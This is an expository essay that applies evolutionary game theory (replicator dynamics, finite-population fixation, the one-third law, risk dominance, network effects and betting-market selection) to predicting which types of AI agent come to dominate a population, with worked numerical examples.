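# Predicting which AI agents come to dominate a population from a few local facts about their behaviour

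## What it means for one type of agent to dominate, and what a local fact is

When people copy, hire or fund agents according to how well those agents do, successful kinds of agent become more common and unsuccessful kinds rarer. Evolutionary game theory is the mathematics of this process. It began in the 1970s with the biologist John Maynard Smith, who wanted to explain why fighting animals so often hold back, and economists later used it to study people who revise their choices, as Sandholm recounts in *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2007). The same mathematics applies to software agents, where the practical question is how much of a population's future one can predict from a few measurements of agents alone or in groups of two or three.

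Suppose that 512 people each use an AI assistant. Now and then, each of them learns which assistant another user has and roughly how satisfied that user is with it, and may switch. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated this situation. Each user chose one of three language models and instructed it to look after either the group or its own user, which makes six possible combinations. The assistants then played repeated games in which they could hold back to benefit everyone or take more for themselves. After each round of games, every user looked at one other user, picked at random, and was more likely to copy that user's combination the better it had done in the games. This process repeated for 2,000 generations. Which combination would have the most users at the end, and what would one have to measure at the start to predict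 it?

The simulated users cared only about payoff and had no brand loyalty or switching costs, so the result is not a forecast for actual products. But the case has all the parts the general theory needs.

### Types, shares and outcomes

A type is a group of agents that behave alike, such as instances of one model with the same standing instruction. The simulation above has six types. A type's share is its fraction of the population or, where money or attention is at stake, its members' fraction of that money or attention. These fractions can differ a lot, since a type with few members may hold most of the money.

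A type dominates if its share of the population tends to one. If new types keep arriving or users sometimes switch at random, no share can settle at one, so a type dominates if its share stays near one. A type vanishes if its share tends to zero, and survives otherwise. Types coexist if two or more survive.

In *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025) set a stricter test for survival, which requires that, with probability one, an agent's share of wealth stay above some fixed positive level in the long run. The two tests disagree only in unusual cases, such as some versions of rock-paper-scissors. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003) explain in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* that the population in these games cycles from nearly all rock to nearly all paper to nearly all scissors, getting closer to each extreme every time. Each type repeatedly comes close to extinction but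 always recovers, so none vanishes or dominates, yet none passes the stricter test.

In game theory, a *dominant strategy* is one that gives a higher payoff than the alternatives whatever the other player does, which is different from dominating a population. In Sandholm's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a defector gets 3 against a cooperator and 1 against another defector, while a cooperator gets 2 and 0 against the same opponents, so defection is dominant. This follows from the payoffs alone, but whether defectors become nearly the whole population also depends on how each type's share changes.

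### Three ways in which shares change

The first is copying, as in the simulation. Sandholm describes a simple rule for it: a user meets another at random and, if the other is doing better, switches with a probability proportional to the difference in payoff. Between any two types, users then flow only towards the better-paid one, at a rate equal to the product of the two shares times the payoff gap. Adding up the flows between one type and all the others gives a net growth of

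share × (own payoff − average payoff).

Willis and colleagues used a noisier rule. On their scale, where payoffs run from 0 to 1, a user copies an equally paid peer half the time, a peer who earns 0.1 more about 52.5% of the time, and a peer who earns 0.1 less about 47.5% of the time. Most of the switching cancels out, leaving a net pull of about 0.05, half the payoff gap. For small gaps, this rule therefore leads to the same formula at half the speed. A multiplier on the payoff gap, called the selection strength, sets how strongly payoffs affect copying. Hofbauer and Sigmund point out that under another rule, where users always switch to a better-paid peer however small the gap, a type grows when its payoff exceeds the median of the types' payoffs instead of the mean.

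Shares of wealth can also change through reinvestment, even if no agent switches type and the number of agents stays the same. In the market that Easley and colleagues analyse, each agent reinvests all its wealth every period. An agent that earns 3% while the average agent earns 1% multiplies its share by 1.03/1.01, an increase of just under 2%.

The third way is replacement, in which a developer retires one model and installs another, or a user cancels one subscription and takes out a new one. The result depends heavily on how the replacement is chosen. Biologists have long used a rule in which one individual dies and the newcomer's type is drawn with a probability proportional to share times payoff, which again favours types that are already common and doing well. But a developer may instead test every candidate directly, including those that nobody uses yet. Sandholm gives a standard formula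 for this kind of choice, the logit rule, under which the chance of picking a type rises exponentially with its payoff divided by a noise level. If two types have fixed payoffs that differ by exactly the noise level, the better one climbs to a share of 73% under the logit rule and stops there, because choosers keep picking the other by mistake. Under proportional copying, the same gap would give the better type nearly the whole population. Unlike direct testing, copying also can't introduce a type that has no users, because there is nobody to copy.

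So a payoff gap alone does not settle who dominates. One has to know the process too.

### The replicator equation

For copying, reinvestment and the biologists' form of replacement, one equation covers the main cases. In discrete time it reads

new share = old share × own payoff ÷ average payoff,

where the average weights each type's payoff by its share. Suppose that one type has 20% of users and a payoff of 6, and the other has 80% and a payoff of 5. The average is 5.2, and the first type's new share is 0.2 × 6 ÷ 5.2, or about 23%. Payoff here means a multiplier, such as the number of copies that each agent leaves or the growth of each dollar.

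The continuous form is the one that copying produced above:

rate of change of share = share × (own payoff − average payoff).

The mathematicians Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker introduced what is now called the replicator equation in 1978, and the rule it expresses is called replicator dynamics. *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (Harper, 2009) derives the equation from the discrete form by letting the time step shrink. This leaves a division by the average payoff, which can be dropped because it affects only how fast the population moves along its path. In this version, payoff means a growth rate rather than a multiplier.

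The most useful property of the equation appears when one divides the share of one type by the share of another. Both have the same average payoff underneath, so it cancels:

new ratio of shares = old ratio × (payoff of A ÷ payoff of B).

In the example, the ratio was 1 to 4, or 0.25. It becomes 0.25 × 6/5 = 0.30, or about 23% to 77%. In continuous time, the logarithm of the ratio grows at a rate equal to A's payoff minus B's, which is called A's growth advantage over B. How A fares against B doesn't depend on whether the whole population is thriving. It doesn't depend on the other types either, as long as their presence doesn't change A's payoff relative to B's.

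Because of the cancellation, harm that falls equally on everyone has no effect on which type wins, so a type can dominate a population while making it worse off. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs above, a defector earns exactly 1 more than a cooperator in any mixture of the two. Defectors therefore take over, and the average payoff falls from 2 to 1 as they do.

Adding the same amount to every agent's payoff changes nothing in the continuous equation, but it matters in the discrete equation, where only a common multiplier cancels. For example, payoffs of 1.02 and 1 differ by 2%, but adding 1 to both makes them 2.02 and 2, which halves the advantage to 1%.

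The same arithmetic describes how beliefs change with evidence and how wealth moves between bettors. Bayes' rule sets the new probability of a hypothesis equal to its old probability times the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, divided by the average of that second probability over all hypotheses. If we replace "probability of a hypothesis" with "share", this is the discrete replicator equation. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) proves that when all bettors stake their money to maximise its long-run growth, each outcome redistributes wealth among them exactly as Bayes' rule would redistribute belief. Ruiz-Serra, Ay and Harré (2026), in *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games*, can therefore interpret a share as part of a population, the weight of a strategy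 in a mix, or a degree of belief. A theorem about which hypothesis a reasoner will come to believe can also tell us which bettor will end up with the money.

### A constant advantage of 2%

Suppose a new type starts with 1% of the population and its payoff is always 2% higher than that of the type making up the rest. The ratio of their shares starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.02 each period. The new type reaches half the population when the ratio reaches 1, after ln 99 ÷ ln 1.02, or about 232, periods. This takes less than eight months if users compare results daily, or about four and a half years if they compare them weekly.

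The share grows slowly at first. It is still only about 2% after 35 periods and just under 7% after 100. It then climbs quickly through the middle range, and takes another 232 periods to go from half to 99%.

The time a newcomer takes to reach half the population depends less on its starting share than on the size of its advantage. With a 2% advantage, a newcomer that starts at 0.1% needs about 349 periods, about 50% longer than if it starts at 1%. For a newcomer starting at 1%, halving the advantage to 1% doubles the wait to about 462 periods. The newcomer eventually dominates in all these cases. With constant payoffs, the sign of the advantage is enough to predict which type will eventually lead, and its size is needed only to predict when.

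### When payoffs depend on who else is present

All this assumed that the measured quantity stays constant. Belief revision comes close to meeting that assumption. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (Shalizi, 2009) calls it an extra simple case of the replicator equation, because the probability that a hypothesis gives to the evidence does not depend on how many people believe the hypothesis. When agents interact, their payoffs usually depend on each type's share of the population, and those shares change with the payoffs, so a measurement that was right on the first day may be wrong by the hundredth.

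The textbook chapter *Replicator Dynamics* gives an example in which Doves share food and Hawks take it. Two Doves get 2 each, a Hawk that meets a Dove gets 3 and leaves it 1, and two Hawks fight and get nothing. A lone Hawk among Doves therefore earns 3 while they earn 2, an advantage of 50%. This advantage shrinks as Hawks spread. When Hawks make up a quarter of the population, they earn 2.25 against the Doves' 1.75, and at one half both earn 1.5 and the growth stops. Someone who correctly measured the lone Hawk's advantage but assumed it would stay at 50% would wrongly predict that Hawks would go from 1% to half of the population in about 11 periods and reach 99% in about 23. Someone who took the same measurement among nine Hawks to one Dove would correctly find Hawks earning 0.3 and Doves 1.1, but would be wrong to predict from this that Doves would dominate.

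Assistants that share an online service are in much the same position. Using the service heavily helps an assistant's own user as long as few other assistants do it. Once many do, the service slows down for all of them. The outcome depends on whether the heavy-using assistants still do better than the restrained ones at that point, and a trial with only one heavy-using assistant does not reveal this.

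### What counts as a local fact

A local fact is something one can measure on a single agent, a pair, or a small group, without watching the whole population change over time. The Hawk's 3 against the Dove's 2 is a local fact, and so is the 2% in the earlier example. Forecasting from a local fact also requires an argument that connects the small setting to the whole population, and these arguments differ in how many further assumptions they need.

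The measurement also has to capture whatever causes the switching. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues kept the replicator equation and changed only its input score, from expected payoff to a logarithmic measure of evidence. In games with a dominant strategy, this reversed the direction of change, so cooperation took over in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Likewise, a benchmark score is a poor guide to which assistant will spread if users switch for reasons the benchmark doesn't measure.

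The most basic candidates for local facts are the payoffs each type gets against the other types and against its own kind. For two types that meet in pairs, there are four such payoffs. For agents that bet or invest, other candidates are how close their probabilities are to the true frequencies and what fraction of their earnings they save.

Testing for conditional cooperation, meaning whether an agent cooperates only when others have done so, takes more work but can still be done on one agent at a time. Willis and colleagues had each model write its strategy as a program before play began, so they could run every program against all 5,461 histories that three opponents can produce in a seven-round game, where a history is just the number of opponents who cooperated in each round. In one of the games, the group-minded programs from Google's Gemini model came closest to the rule "cooperate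 only if all three others just did", while those from the Claude and GPT models came closer to "cooperate if at least one did". A developer can run this test before release and reject a program that looks dangerous.

Early growth is the most direct of these measurements, since it requires no theory of why a type does well. Comparing the ratio of shares at two moments gives the growth advantage. But sampling noise can hide a small advantage. A type with a 2% advantage per period grows from a 1% share to 1.22% in ten periods. A survey of 1,000 users would find about ten of them at the start and twelve at the end, and chance alone moves such a count by about three either way.

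## Theory: what a payoff table for two types can foretell

When two types of agent meet in pairs, four payoffs describe the possible outcomes. A developer can measure all four in trial games before either type has any users. We call the types A and B and label the payoffs as follows.

| | against an A | against a B |
|---|---|---|
| An A earns | a | b |
| A B earns | c | d |

A standard example is a Prisoner's Dilemma that the same two agents play for several rounds. In each round, each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. Type A is Tit for Tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments made this strategy famous. Type B is Always Defect.

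Over ten rounds, two Tit for Tat agents earn 30 each and two Always Defect agents earn 10 each. When the two types meet, Tit for Tat gets 0 in the first round and Always Defect gets 5. Both then defect for the remaining nine rounds, so Tit for Tat finishes with 9 and Always Defect with 14. So a = 30, b = 9, c = 14 and d = 10.

### Four outcomes in a large mixed population

Suppose that the population is very large and that every agent is equally likely to meet every other. If A's share is x, an A earns ax + b(1 − x) on average and a B earns cx + d(1 − x). A's lead over B is therefore

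(a − c)x + (b − d)(1 − x).

Under replicator dynamics, A's share grows whenever its lead is positive. The lead changes linearly with A's share, from b − d when A is very rare to a − c when nearly all agents are A. It can therefore change sign at most once, so the signs at the two ends determine the outcome.

| A when rare | A when common | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| ahead (b > d) | ahead (a > c) | A dominates |
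| behind (b < d) | behind (a < c) | B dominates |
| ahead (b > d) | behind (a < c) | A and B coexist |
| behind (b < d) | ahead (a > c) | whichever type starts on the right side of a tipping point dominates |

In the last two rows the lead is zero at the share

x* = (d − b)/(a − b − c + d).

In the earlier Hawks and Doves example, x* is one half, and the population settles there from any starting mix of the two. For Tit for Tat over ten rounds, x* is 1/17, or about 5.9%, and the population moves away from it, so Tit for Tat dies out if it starts at 5% and takes over if it starts at 7%.

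The tipping point depends heavily on the number of rounds. Over n rounds the four payoffs are 3n, n − 1, n + 4 and n, which gives a tipping point of x* = 1/(2n − 3). This is about 0.5% with 100 rounds and one third with three rounds. With two rounds or fewer there is no tipping point, because Always Defect never earns less than the other type.

How strongly payoffs affect copying changes only how fast this happens. The classification requires that agents meet at random in pairs, that there are only two types, and that agents never take up a type at random (no mutation). Pairs matter because they make the lead a straight line. In the four-player games that Willis and colleagues used, the lead can be a curve that crosses zero up to three times, in which case its two ends no longer determine what happens in between.

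### Strategies that resist rare newcomers

In 1973 Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the evolutionarily stable strategy, a strategy that no rare alternative can displace once nearly everyone uses it. B is evolutionarily stable against A if d > b. If d = b, A and B do equally well against B, so the outcome depends on the rare meetings with A, and B is stable if c > a.

In the ten-round game, Tit for Tat and Always Defect are each evolutionarily stable against the other. A forecaster can therefore use evolutionary stability to identify which types can hold a population they already fill, but not to predict which of them will come to fill it. Stability also depends on the rivals considered, since a strategy that resists one may be displaced by another.

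In the definition, newcomers are a tiny fraction of an infinite population. Real newcomers arrive in whole numbers, often one at a time, and what happens to the first few depends heavily on luck.

### One newcomer among N agents

Biologists study this with the replacement rule from the previous section, called the Moran process after the statistician Patrick Moran. A copy of one agent, chosen with probability proportional to its fitness, replaces a random agent, so the population size N stays constant. Without mutation, one type eventually takes over the whole population. The fixation probability of a single A is the chance that its descendants take over.

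In 2004, Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues, in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, set fitness equal to 1 − w + w × payoff, where w is the selection strength and runs from 0 to 1. At w = 0 payoffs have no effect, every agent has the same chance of becoming the common ancestor, and the fixation probability is 1/N. This is the neutral benchmark. For other values of w the fixation probability is

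ρ = 1 / (1 + the sum, for k from 1 to N − 1, of r₁ × r₂ × … × rₖ),

where rᵢ is B's fitness divided by A's when there are i agents of type A.

The earlier forecast that a type with a constant 2% advantage will dominate is certain only in an infinite population. According to the formula, a single newcomer with 2% higher fitness in a Moran process with 512 agents takes over with a probability of only about 2%. That is ten times the chance for a newcomer with no advantage, but about 98 in 100 such newcomers still vanish. Five newcomers among the 512, or about 1% of the population, succeed about 9% of the time. In a population of 10,000, a 1% share is 100 agents, and they succeed about 86% of the time. Starting with more copies is the main protection a slightly better type has against bad luck, and with a 2% advantage it needs about 150 copies for a 95% chance of taking over.

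### The one-third law

With a constant advantage, a newcomer always beats the neutral benchmark. Tit for Tat among defectors starts at a disadvantage and gains an advantage only after passing the tipping point, so it's less obvious how its chances compare with 1/N. Nowak and colleagues found a simple answer for weak selection, where w is close to zero. In a large population, a single A has a better than neutral chance of taking over if

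a + 2b > c + 2d.

When each type does best against its own kind, this is the same as x* < 1/3.

The weights 1 and 2 come from the formula for ρ. The fitness ratio when there is one A enters every product in the sum, the ratio when there are two enters all but one, and the ratio when there are N − 1 enters only the last. Under weak selection the products turn into sums, so A's lead at share x gets a weight proportional to 1 − x. The average share under these weights is one third. Because A's lead changes linearly with its share, the weighted average of the lead equals its value at one third, where an agent meets one A for every two Bs. *Finite populations with frequency-dependent selection* (2012) relates the rule to an argument about individual encounters, in which an agent meets B-players twice as often as A-players on average.

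For ten rounds, the sum for Tit for Tat is 30 + 18 = 48, and the sum for defectors is 14 + 20 = 34. A lone Tit for Tat agent therefore has a better-than-chance probability of taking over the population, even though it earns less than every defector around it. For three rounds, both sums are 13.

In smaller populations Tit for Tat needs more rounds, because an agent cannot meet itself. A lone Tit for Tat never meets its own kind, and each defector has one fewer defector to meet. Nowak and colleagues give the exact condition for weak selection in a population of N:

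a(N − 2) + b(2N − 1) > c(N + 1) + d(2N − 4).

With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the average number of rounds must exceed 6.75 in a population of four agents and 10.5 in a population of three. With only two agents, the condition reduces to b > c, so all that matters is which agent scores higher against the other. A small population can even reverse the dominance shown in the payoff table. In one of the paper's examples, B does better than A at every share in a large population, yet in populations of up to 17 agents A resists replacement by B, but not the reverse.

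The one-third law applies to large populations only when selection is weak enough for chance to carry a rare type toward the tipping point. For any fixed selection strength above zero, the fixation probability of a newcomer that is at a disadvantage when rare tends to zero as the population grows. Nowak and colleagues show that Tit for Tat's chance of fixation, relative to the neutral chance, typically rises with population size and then falls. With the ten-round payoffs and w = 0.001, their formula gives about 1.2 times the neutral chance among 100 agents and about 5 times among 10,000. Beyond about 100,000 agents, Tit for Tat's chance drops below the neutral one, because so many Tit for Tat agents would have to appear by luck to reach the tipping point.

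Even where the law applies, a newcomer can do better than chance and still almost always fail to take over. Among 10,000 agents, a newcomer with five times the neutral chance succeeds about once in 2,000 attempts. The law is most useful when newcomers keep arriving, as they do when many users experiment, and we want to predict whether one will eventually take over.

### How far the one-third law carries over

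Developers and users do not follow the Moran process, so it matters how much the result depends on it. *Universality of weak selection* (2010) credits Lessard and Ladret with a proof that covers every process whose family trees follow a standard pattern called Kingman's coalescent, a class that includes a huge number of models in population genetics. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008) gives the same weak-selection formula for many processes, so the law doesn't depend on one way of choosing who is copied.

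The one-third law depends on how payoff translates into success. *Role of the effective payoff function in evolutionary game dynamics* (2018) replaces the usual linear relation with a general function for fitness or for the chance of being imitated. A single constant describes how that function first responds as selection increases from zero. The law holds if the constant is positive and is reversed if it is negative. If the constant is zero, the result depends on finer details of the function.

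The theory also assumes a fixed population size, which agents on a growing service would not have. In the simulations of *Effects of population growth on the success of invading mutants* (2016), stronger selection could raise a newcomer's chance of fixation in a growing population even when the tipping point was at or above one third. *Evolutionary Multiplayer Games* (2014) explains that under strong selection the criterion for stability becomes the one for infinite populations, so a resident that has a higher payoff than rare newcomers is safe wherever the tipping point lies.

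### Which type is more common in the long run

Suppose now that agents occasionally take up a type at random. Neither type can vanish for good, and the population may move back and forth between nearly all A and nearly all B. If such mutations are rare, A holds the population more of the time when a lone A among Bs has a higher fixation probability than a lone B among As. In a large mixed population, this is so when

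a + b > c + d.

Economists call A *risk-dominant* if it earns more than B against an opponent who is equally likely to be either type. When A earns more than B against A, and B earns more than A against B, this is equivalent to x* < 1/2, where x* is the starting share of A above which A takes over. The risk-dominant type can therefore win from the wider range of starting shares.

*Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) derives the condition from a model in which agents move towards the type with the higher payoff except when they make mistakes. The outcome depends on how many mistakes it takes to tip the population from one type to the other. If 170 agents playing the ten-round game all start as Always Defect, 12 have to switch by mistake at about the same time before Tit for Tat earns more. If they all start as Tit for Tat, 159 have to switch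 before defection earns more. As mistakes become rarer, the chance of 159 such switches relative to the chance of 12 shrinks towards zero, and the population spends nearly all its time playing Tit for Tat. A related model that H. Peyton Young published the same year also selects the risk-dominant type.

The long run can take a very long time to arrive. If each of the 170 agents has a 1% chance per period of switching by mistake, and all mistakes are corrected before the next period, 12 or more mistakes coincide about once in five million periods. *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) cites Glenn Ellison's observation that population-wide switches can take an incredibly long time, and later work showing that they happen sooner when the population can change in small steps. If the 170 agents start out defecting, the better prediction for most practical purposes would be that they keep defecting.

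The prediction also requires mistakes to be about equally likely in both directions. James Bergin and Barton Lipman proved in 1996 that, with suitable mistake rates, any stable state of the underlying process can be the one that lasts. If users of one assistant try alternatives far more often than users of another, the payoffs alone do not determine which assistant is more common.

Risk dominance is easier to satisfy than the one-third law. When x* lies between one third and one half, A is more common in the long run even though, under weak selection, a single newcomer of either type is less likely than a neutral one to replace the other type. When A is Tit for Tat, three questions about a large mixed population each have a different threshold for the average number of rounds.

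| Question | Condition | Rounds needed | Selection and mutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can Tit for Tat hold a population it already fills? | a > c | more than 2 | any selection strength, no mutation |
| Is Tit for Tat more common in the long run? | a + b > c + d | more than 2.5 | mutation equally likely both ways; any selection strength for many copying rules |
| Does a lone Tit for Tat have a better than neutral chance of taking over? | a + 2b > c + 2d | more than 3 | weak selection, no further mutation before one type takes over |

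### One more number for who meets whom

Agents on a real network mostly deal with a few others, and those others may be more likely than average to be of the same type. Tarnita, Ohtsuki and colleagues (2009), in *Strategy selection in structured populations*, proved that under weak selection a single additional number, σ, covers the effect of all this on which type is more common in the long run. A is the more common type if

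σa + b > c + σd.

The number σ depends on the network, the population size, the mutation rate and the rule for replacing agents, but not on the payoffs. It measures how much payoffs between agents of the same type count relative to payoffs between agents of different types. In a well-mixed population of N agents, σ is (N − 2)/N, which approaches 1 as N grows and gives risk dominance again.

The proof uses symmetry. When selection is weak, a small change in any payoff shifts A's average share in proportion, so the condition must compare a weighted sum of a and b with a weighted sum of c and d. Swapping the names of the two types must not change the result, so a and d must have the same weight, as must b and c, and only the ratio of the two weights remains to be found. The argument requires that the replacement rule treat the types differently only through their payoffs and respond smoothly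 as selection increases from zero. A further mild condition, that earning more against the other type does not harm A, determines the direction of the inequality.

Because σ does not depend on the payoffs, a developer can find it with one simple game and use it for others. In the simplest case, a cooperator gives up some of its own payoff to raise another agent's, and a defector does nothing. If cooperators become the more common type once the recipient gains more than R times what the cooperator gives up, then σ = (R + 1)/(R − 1). A developer who found by simulation that R is 4 on some network would get σ = 5/3, and could apply that value to any other pair of types on the same network, as long as selection is weak and agents are replaced in the same way.

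For Tit for Tat the condition becomes n > 5/(2σ). With σ = 5/3, it needs more than 1.5 rounds on average instead of 2.5. With σ = 3, a single round is enough. Tit for Tat cooperates in a single round, so unconditional cooperators would also outnumber defectors.

The shape of the network can matter as much as its number of links. Tarnita and colleagues found that if a random agent is removed and its neighbours compete to fill the gap, σ approaches 3 on a large ring, where everyone has two neighbours. Under the same rule, σ is 1 on a star, where one central agent is linked to all the others, although the average number of neighbours is also close to two. σ also depends on the mutation rate. On a ring of five agents, it is 1.4 when mutation is very rare, but it was about 1.27 in simulations where one copy in five took a random type.

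### Benefit, cost and the number of neighbours

The values of σ for networks in which everyone has the same number of neighbours come from an earlier result. In 2006, Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, studied cooperators who pay a cost for each neighbour so that the neighbour receives a benefit. In a mixed population defectors always win this game. On a network with k neighbours per agent, a lone cooperator has a better than neutral chance of taking over, and a lone defector a worse one, if

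benefit ÷ cost > k.

This holds under *death–birth* updating, in which a random agent dies and its neighbours compete for the empty place in proportion to their fitness. Cooperators tend to form clusters because copies stay close to their parents. When a cooperator and a defector are next to the same empty place, the cooperator therefore has, under weak selection, on average exactly one more cooperating neighbour than the defector. It receives one extra benefit but pays k costs that the defector avoids, so its average fitness is higher if the benefit is greater than k times the cost.

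A small change to the updating rule removes the effect. Under *birth–death* updating, an agent reproduces with probability proportional to its fitness, and its copy replaces a random neighbour. The contest is then between a cooperator and a defector who are neighbours. The cooperator still has one more cooperator among its other neighbours, but the defector has the cooperator itself as a neighbour, so both receive the same benefits and only the cooperator bears the cost. Defectors therefore have the advantage whatever the ratio of benefit to cost. The result is intermediate when a random agent reconsiders its strategy and either keeps it or imitates a neighbour. Ohtsuki and colleagues found that cooperation then needs a ratio above k + 2.

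With a benefit of 5 and a cost of 1, cooperation does better than chance under death–birth updating when each agent has four neighbours. If agents can also keep their current strategy, cooperation does better than chance with two neighbours but not with three. If successful agents replace random neighbours, cooperation does not do better than chance on any network where every agent has the same number of neighbours.

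Each of these rules could describe AI assistants. *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* (Nowak, Tarnita and Antal, 2010) interprets death–birth updating as social learning, where a random individual decides to change and chooses among its neighbours' strategies according to their success. This roughly describes a user whose subscription has lapsed and who asks colleagues what to buy next. Birth–death updating is a closer fit if the best-performing assistants win contracts at the expense of whichever assistants happen to be nearby. Two firms with the same payoffs and networks could therefore see opposite results if their assistants spread by different rules.

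The rule is an approximation for weak selection, rare mutation and populations much larger than k. Ohtsuki and colleagues checked it with a million simulated runs per setting, on networks of 100 and 500 agents with between 2 and 10 neighbours each. In these runs, a ratio above k was necessary but not always sufficient. The rule fit better with 500 agents than with 100, and worst on irregular networks with many links per agent.

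### When early success is enough to predict takeover

The simplest forecast is that a type that grows when rare will take over. This works when the newcomer differs only slightly from the residents, as a minor update to a model might. It fails for the Hawk, which grows when rare but stops at half the population.

To see why, suppose agents play Hawk only some of the time. If residents do so with probability q and newcomers with probability p, rare newcomers lead by (p − q)(1 − 2q) under the payoffs of the Hawk–Dove example. Once newcomers make up nearly the whole population, they lead by (p − q)(1 − 2p). Among pure Doves, newcomers who play Hawk 1% of the time start with a lead of 0.01 and still lead by 0.0098 when they are nearly everyone, so they take over. Newcomers who always play Hawk go from a lead of 1 to a deficit of 1. The smaller the difference between the types, the less the newcomers'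 lead changes, relative to its initial size, as they spread.

The same idea holds in a broad class of models where the total population can also rise and fall. Geritz, Gyllenberg and colleagues (2002) proved in *Invasion dynamics and attractor inheritance* that if newcomers are similar enough to the residents and arrive when the population is near a stable state, the total population stays near that state throughout. This rules out most cases of "the resident strikes back", biologists' name for an invasion that tips the residents into a different stable state where the newcomers can no longer survive. It also rules out invasions that drive both types extinct. Both outcomes remain possible where a small change in the residents' behaviour would abruptly change or destroy their stable state.

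The 2002 theorem allows the two types to coexist. *Resident-invader dynamics and the coexistence of similar strategies* (Geritz, 2004) gives the conditions for takeover. The residents must be a single type at a stable population size, in a population without age groups or other internal structure. Most importantly, small changes in behaviour must bring a clear gain or loss. If they bring neither, the residents are at a *singular* strategy, and even very similar newcomers may invade without taking over.

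In the Hawk–Dove example, the singular strategy is to play Hawk half the time, and the forecast works near that point only if the types are very similar. Residents who play Hawk 45% of the time lose to newcomers who play it 48% of the time. Newcomers who play it 60% of the time also grow when rare, because their payoff is 0.015 higher than the residents'. But their payoff would be 0.03 lower if they made up nearly the whole population, so the two types coexist.

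A second trial can tell these cases apart. Geritz also proved that for similar types, again with some exceptions, the outcome depends only on whether each type grows when it is rare among the other. If only one does, it takes over. If both do, they coexist, and if neither does, there is a tipping point. These are the same four outcomes as in the payoff table, but this result does not require agents to meet in pairs. A developer could therefore put a few updated agents among many old ones, then a few old agents among many updated ones, and see whether the rare type grows each time. When the types differ a lot, these trials can mislead, because the lead may change sign more than once between the two population mixes tested.

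## Theory: accuracy, saving and risk in betting markets

In the simplest betting markets, the accuracy of each agent's forecasts and the fraction of its wealth it keeps in play are enough to determine who ends up with the money. Both can be measured on each agent alone, without a full simulation of the market, even though an agent's earnings depend on everyone else's bets, which set the odds.

Economists came to this subject through a debate about firms. Critics of the standard theory objected that managers lack the information to maximise profits. Armen Alchian in 1950 and Milton Friedman in 1953 answered that firms that happen to act like profit maximisers will grow, while the others lose resources. The *market selection hypothesis* applies the same reasoning to finance. Under this hypothesis, traders with accurate beliefs take money from those with inaccurate ones, until the accurate traders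 hold nearly all the wealth and their beliefs set the prices.

*Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) notes that economists relied on this argument for decades before anyone examined it formally. The argument is less obvious than it sounds, because doing well by one's own standards does not guarantee survival. The paper cites a model by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner in which firms that maximise their owners' expected dividends almost surely fail in finite time, while firms with other aims have a chance of lasting for ever.

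### How bets become wealth

Suppose one of several outcomes occurs in each round. Every agent divides all its wealth among bets on the outcomes, and those who bet on the outcome that occurs share the whole pot in proportion to their bets on it. Economists describe the same arrangement with *Arrow securities*, assets that each pay one unit if a particular outcome occurs and nothing otherwise. A market is *complete* if traders can bet on every outcome separately, either directly or by combining other assets.

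If total wealth is 1, the price of a bet on an outcome is the average fraction that agents stake on it, weighted by their wealth. An agent's share then changes according to

new share = old share × fraction staked on the outcome that occurred ÷ price of that outcome.

This is the discrete replicator equation, with the stake as the payoff and the price as the average payoff.

Take an event whose true chance is 0.6 in every round. Agent A stakes 60% of its wealth on the event and 40% against it, while agent B stakes 70% and 30%. If they start with equal wealth, the price of the event is 0.65. When the event occurs, A's share of total wealth falls from 50% to 0.5 × 0.6 ÷ 0.65, or about 46%. When it doesn't, A's share rises to about 57%.

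The price cancels from the ratio of the two agents' wealth, just as the average payoff cancels from the ratio of two types' shares in any replicator equation. Easley and colleagues base their analysis on this fact. Whatever the price, A's wealth relative to B's is multiplied by 0.6/0.7, or 6/7, when the event occurs and by 0.4/0.3, or 4/3, when it doesn't.

### The relative-entropy law

In ten typical rounds the event occurs six times, so A's wealth relative to B's grows by a factor of (6/7)⁶ × (4/3)⁴, or about 1.25. On average, the logarithm of the ratio rises each round by

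0.6 × ln(6/7) + 0.4 × ln(4/3) ≈ 0.0226 nats.

After 200 rounds the expected total is about 4.5 nats. At that total, A's wealth relative to B's has grown about 90-fold, so if they started equal, A holds about 99% of the money. B is ahead at this point through luck about 6% of the time.

B gains on A in 60% of the rounds, but its gains are smaller than its losses. Anyone who predicted the winner by counting the rounds each agent won would therefore choose the wrong agent.

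The general rule uses the relative entropy of a forecast, which is

the sum over outcomes of true chance × ln(true chance ÷ forecast).

It is zero for a perfect forecast and positive for any other. Over many independent rounds, each outcome occurs about as often as its true chance implies. The log of the wealth ratio therefore grows at an average rate equal to the sum of true chance × ln(A's stake ÷ B's stake). Adding and subtracting the logarithm of the true chance splits this sum into two relative entropies:

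A's growth advantage over B = B's relative entropy − A's relative entropy.

In the example A's relative entropy is zero, so the 0.0226 nats are entirely due to B's error.

Among any number of agents whose stakes never change, the one with the lowest relative entropy dominates, and the price converges to that agent's forecast. Selection therefore cannot make the market more accurate than its best forecaster. If the true chance is 0.6 and two equally rich bettors stake 50% and 70%, the price starts at 0.6. But their relative entropies are 0.0201 and 0.0226, so the 50% bettor slowly takes over and the price drifts to 0.5.

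Relative entropy penalises overconfidence especially heavily. Suppose an event happens 95% of the time. A forecaster who always gives it 99% has a relative entropy of 0.041, and one who always gives it 87% has 0.036. The 87% forecaster is off by twice as much but ends up with the money, because the 99% forecaster loses so much in the few rounds when the event doesn't happen.

A tester can compare two agents without knowing the true chances, because the true chance cancels in the difference between them. This leaves the average gap between the logarithms of the probabilities that each agent gave to what happened, which the tester can compute from past forecasts before either agent has bet any money. For A and B, the expected gap reaches twice its standard error after about 370 forecasts.

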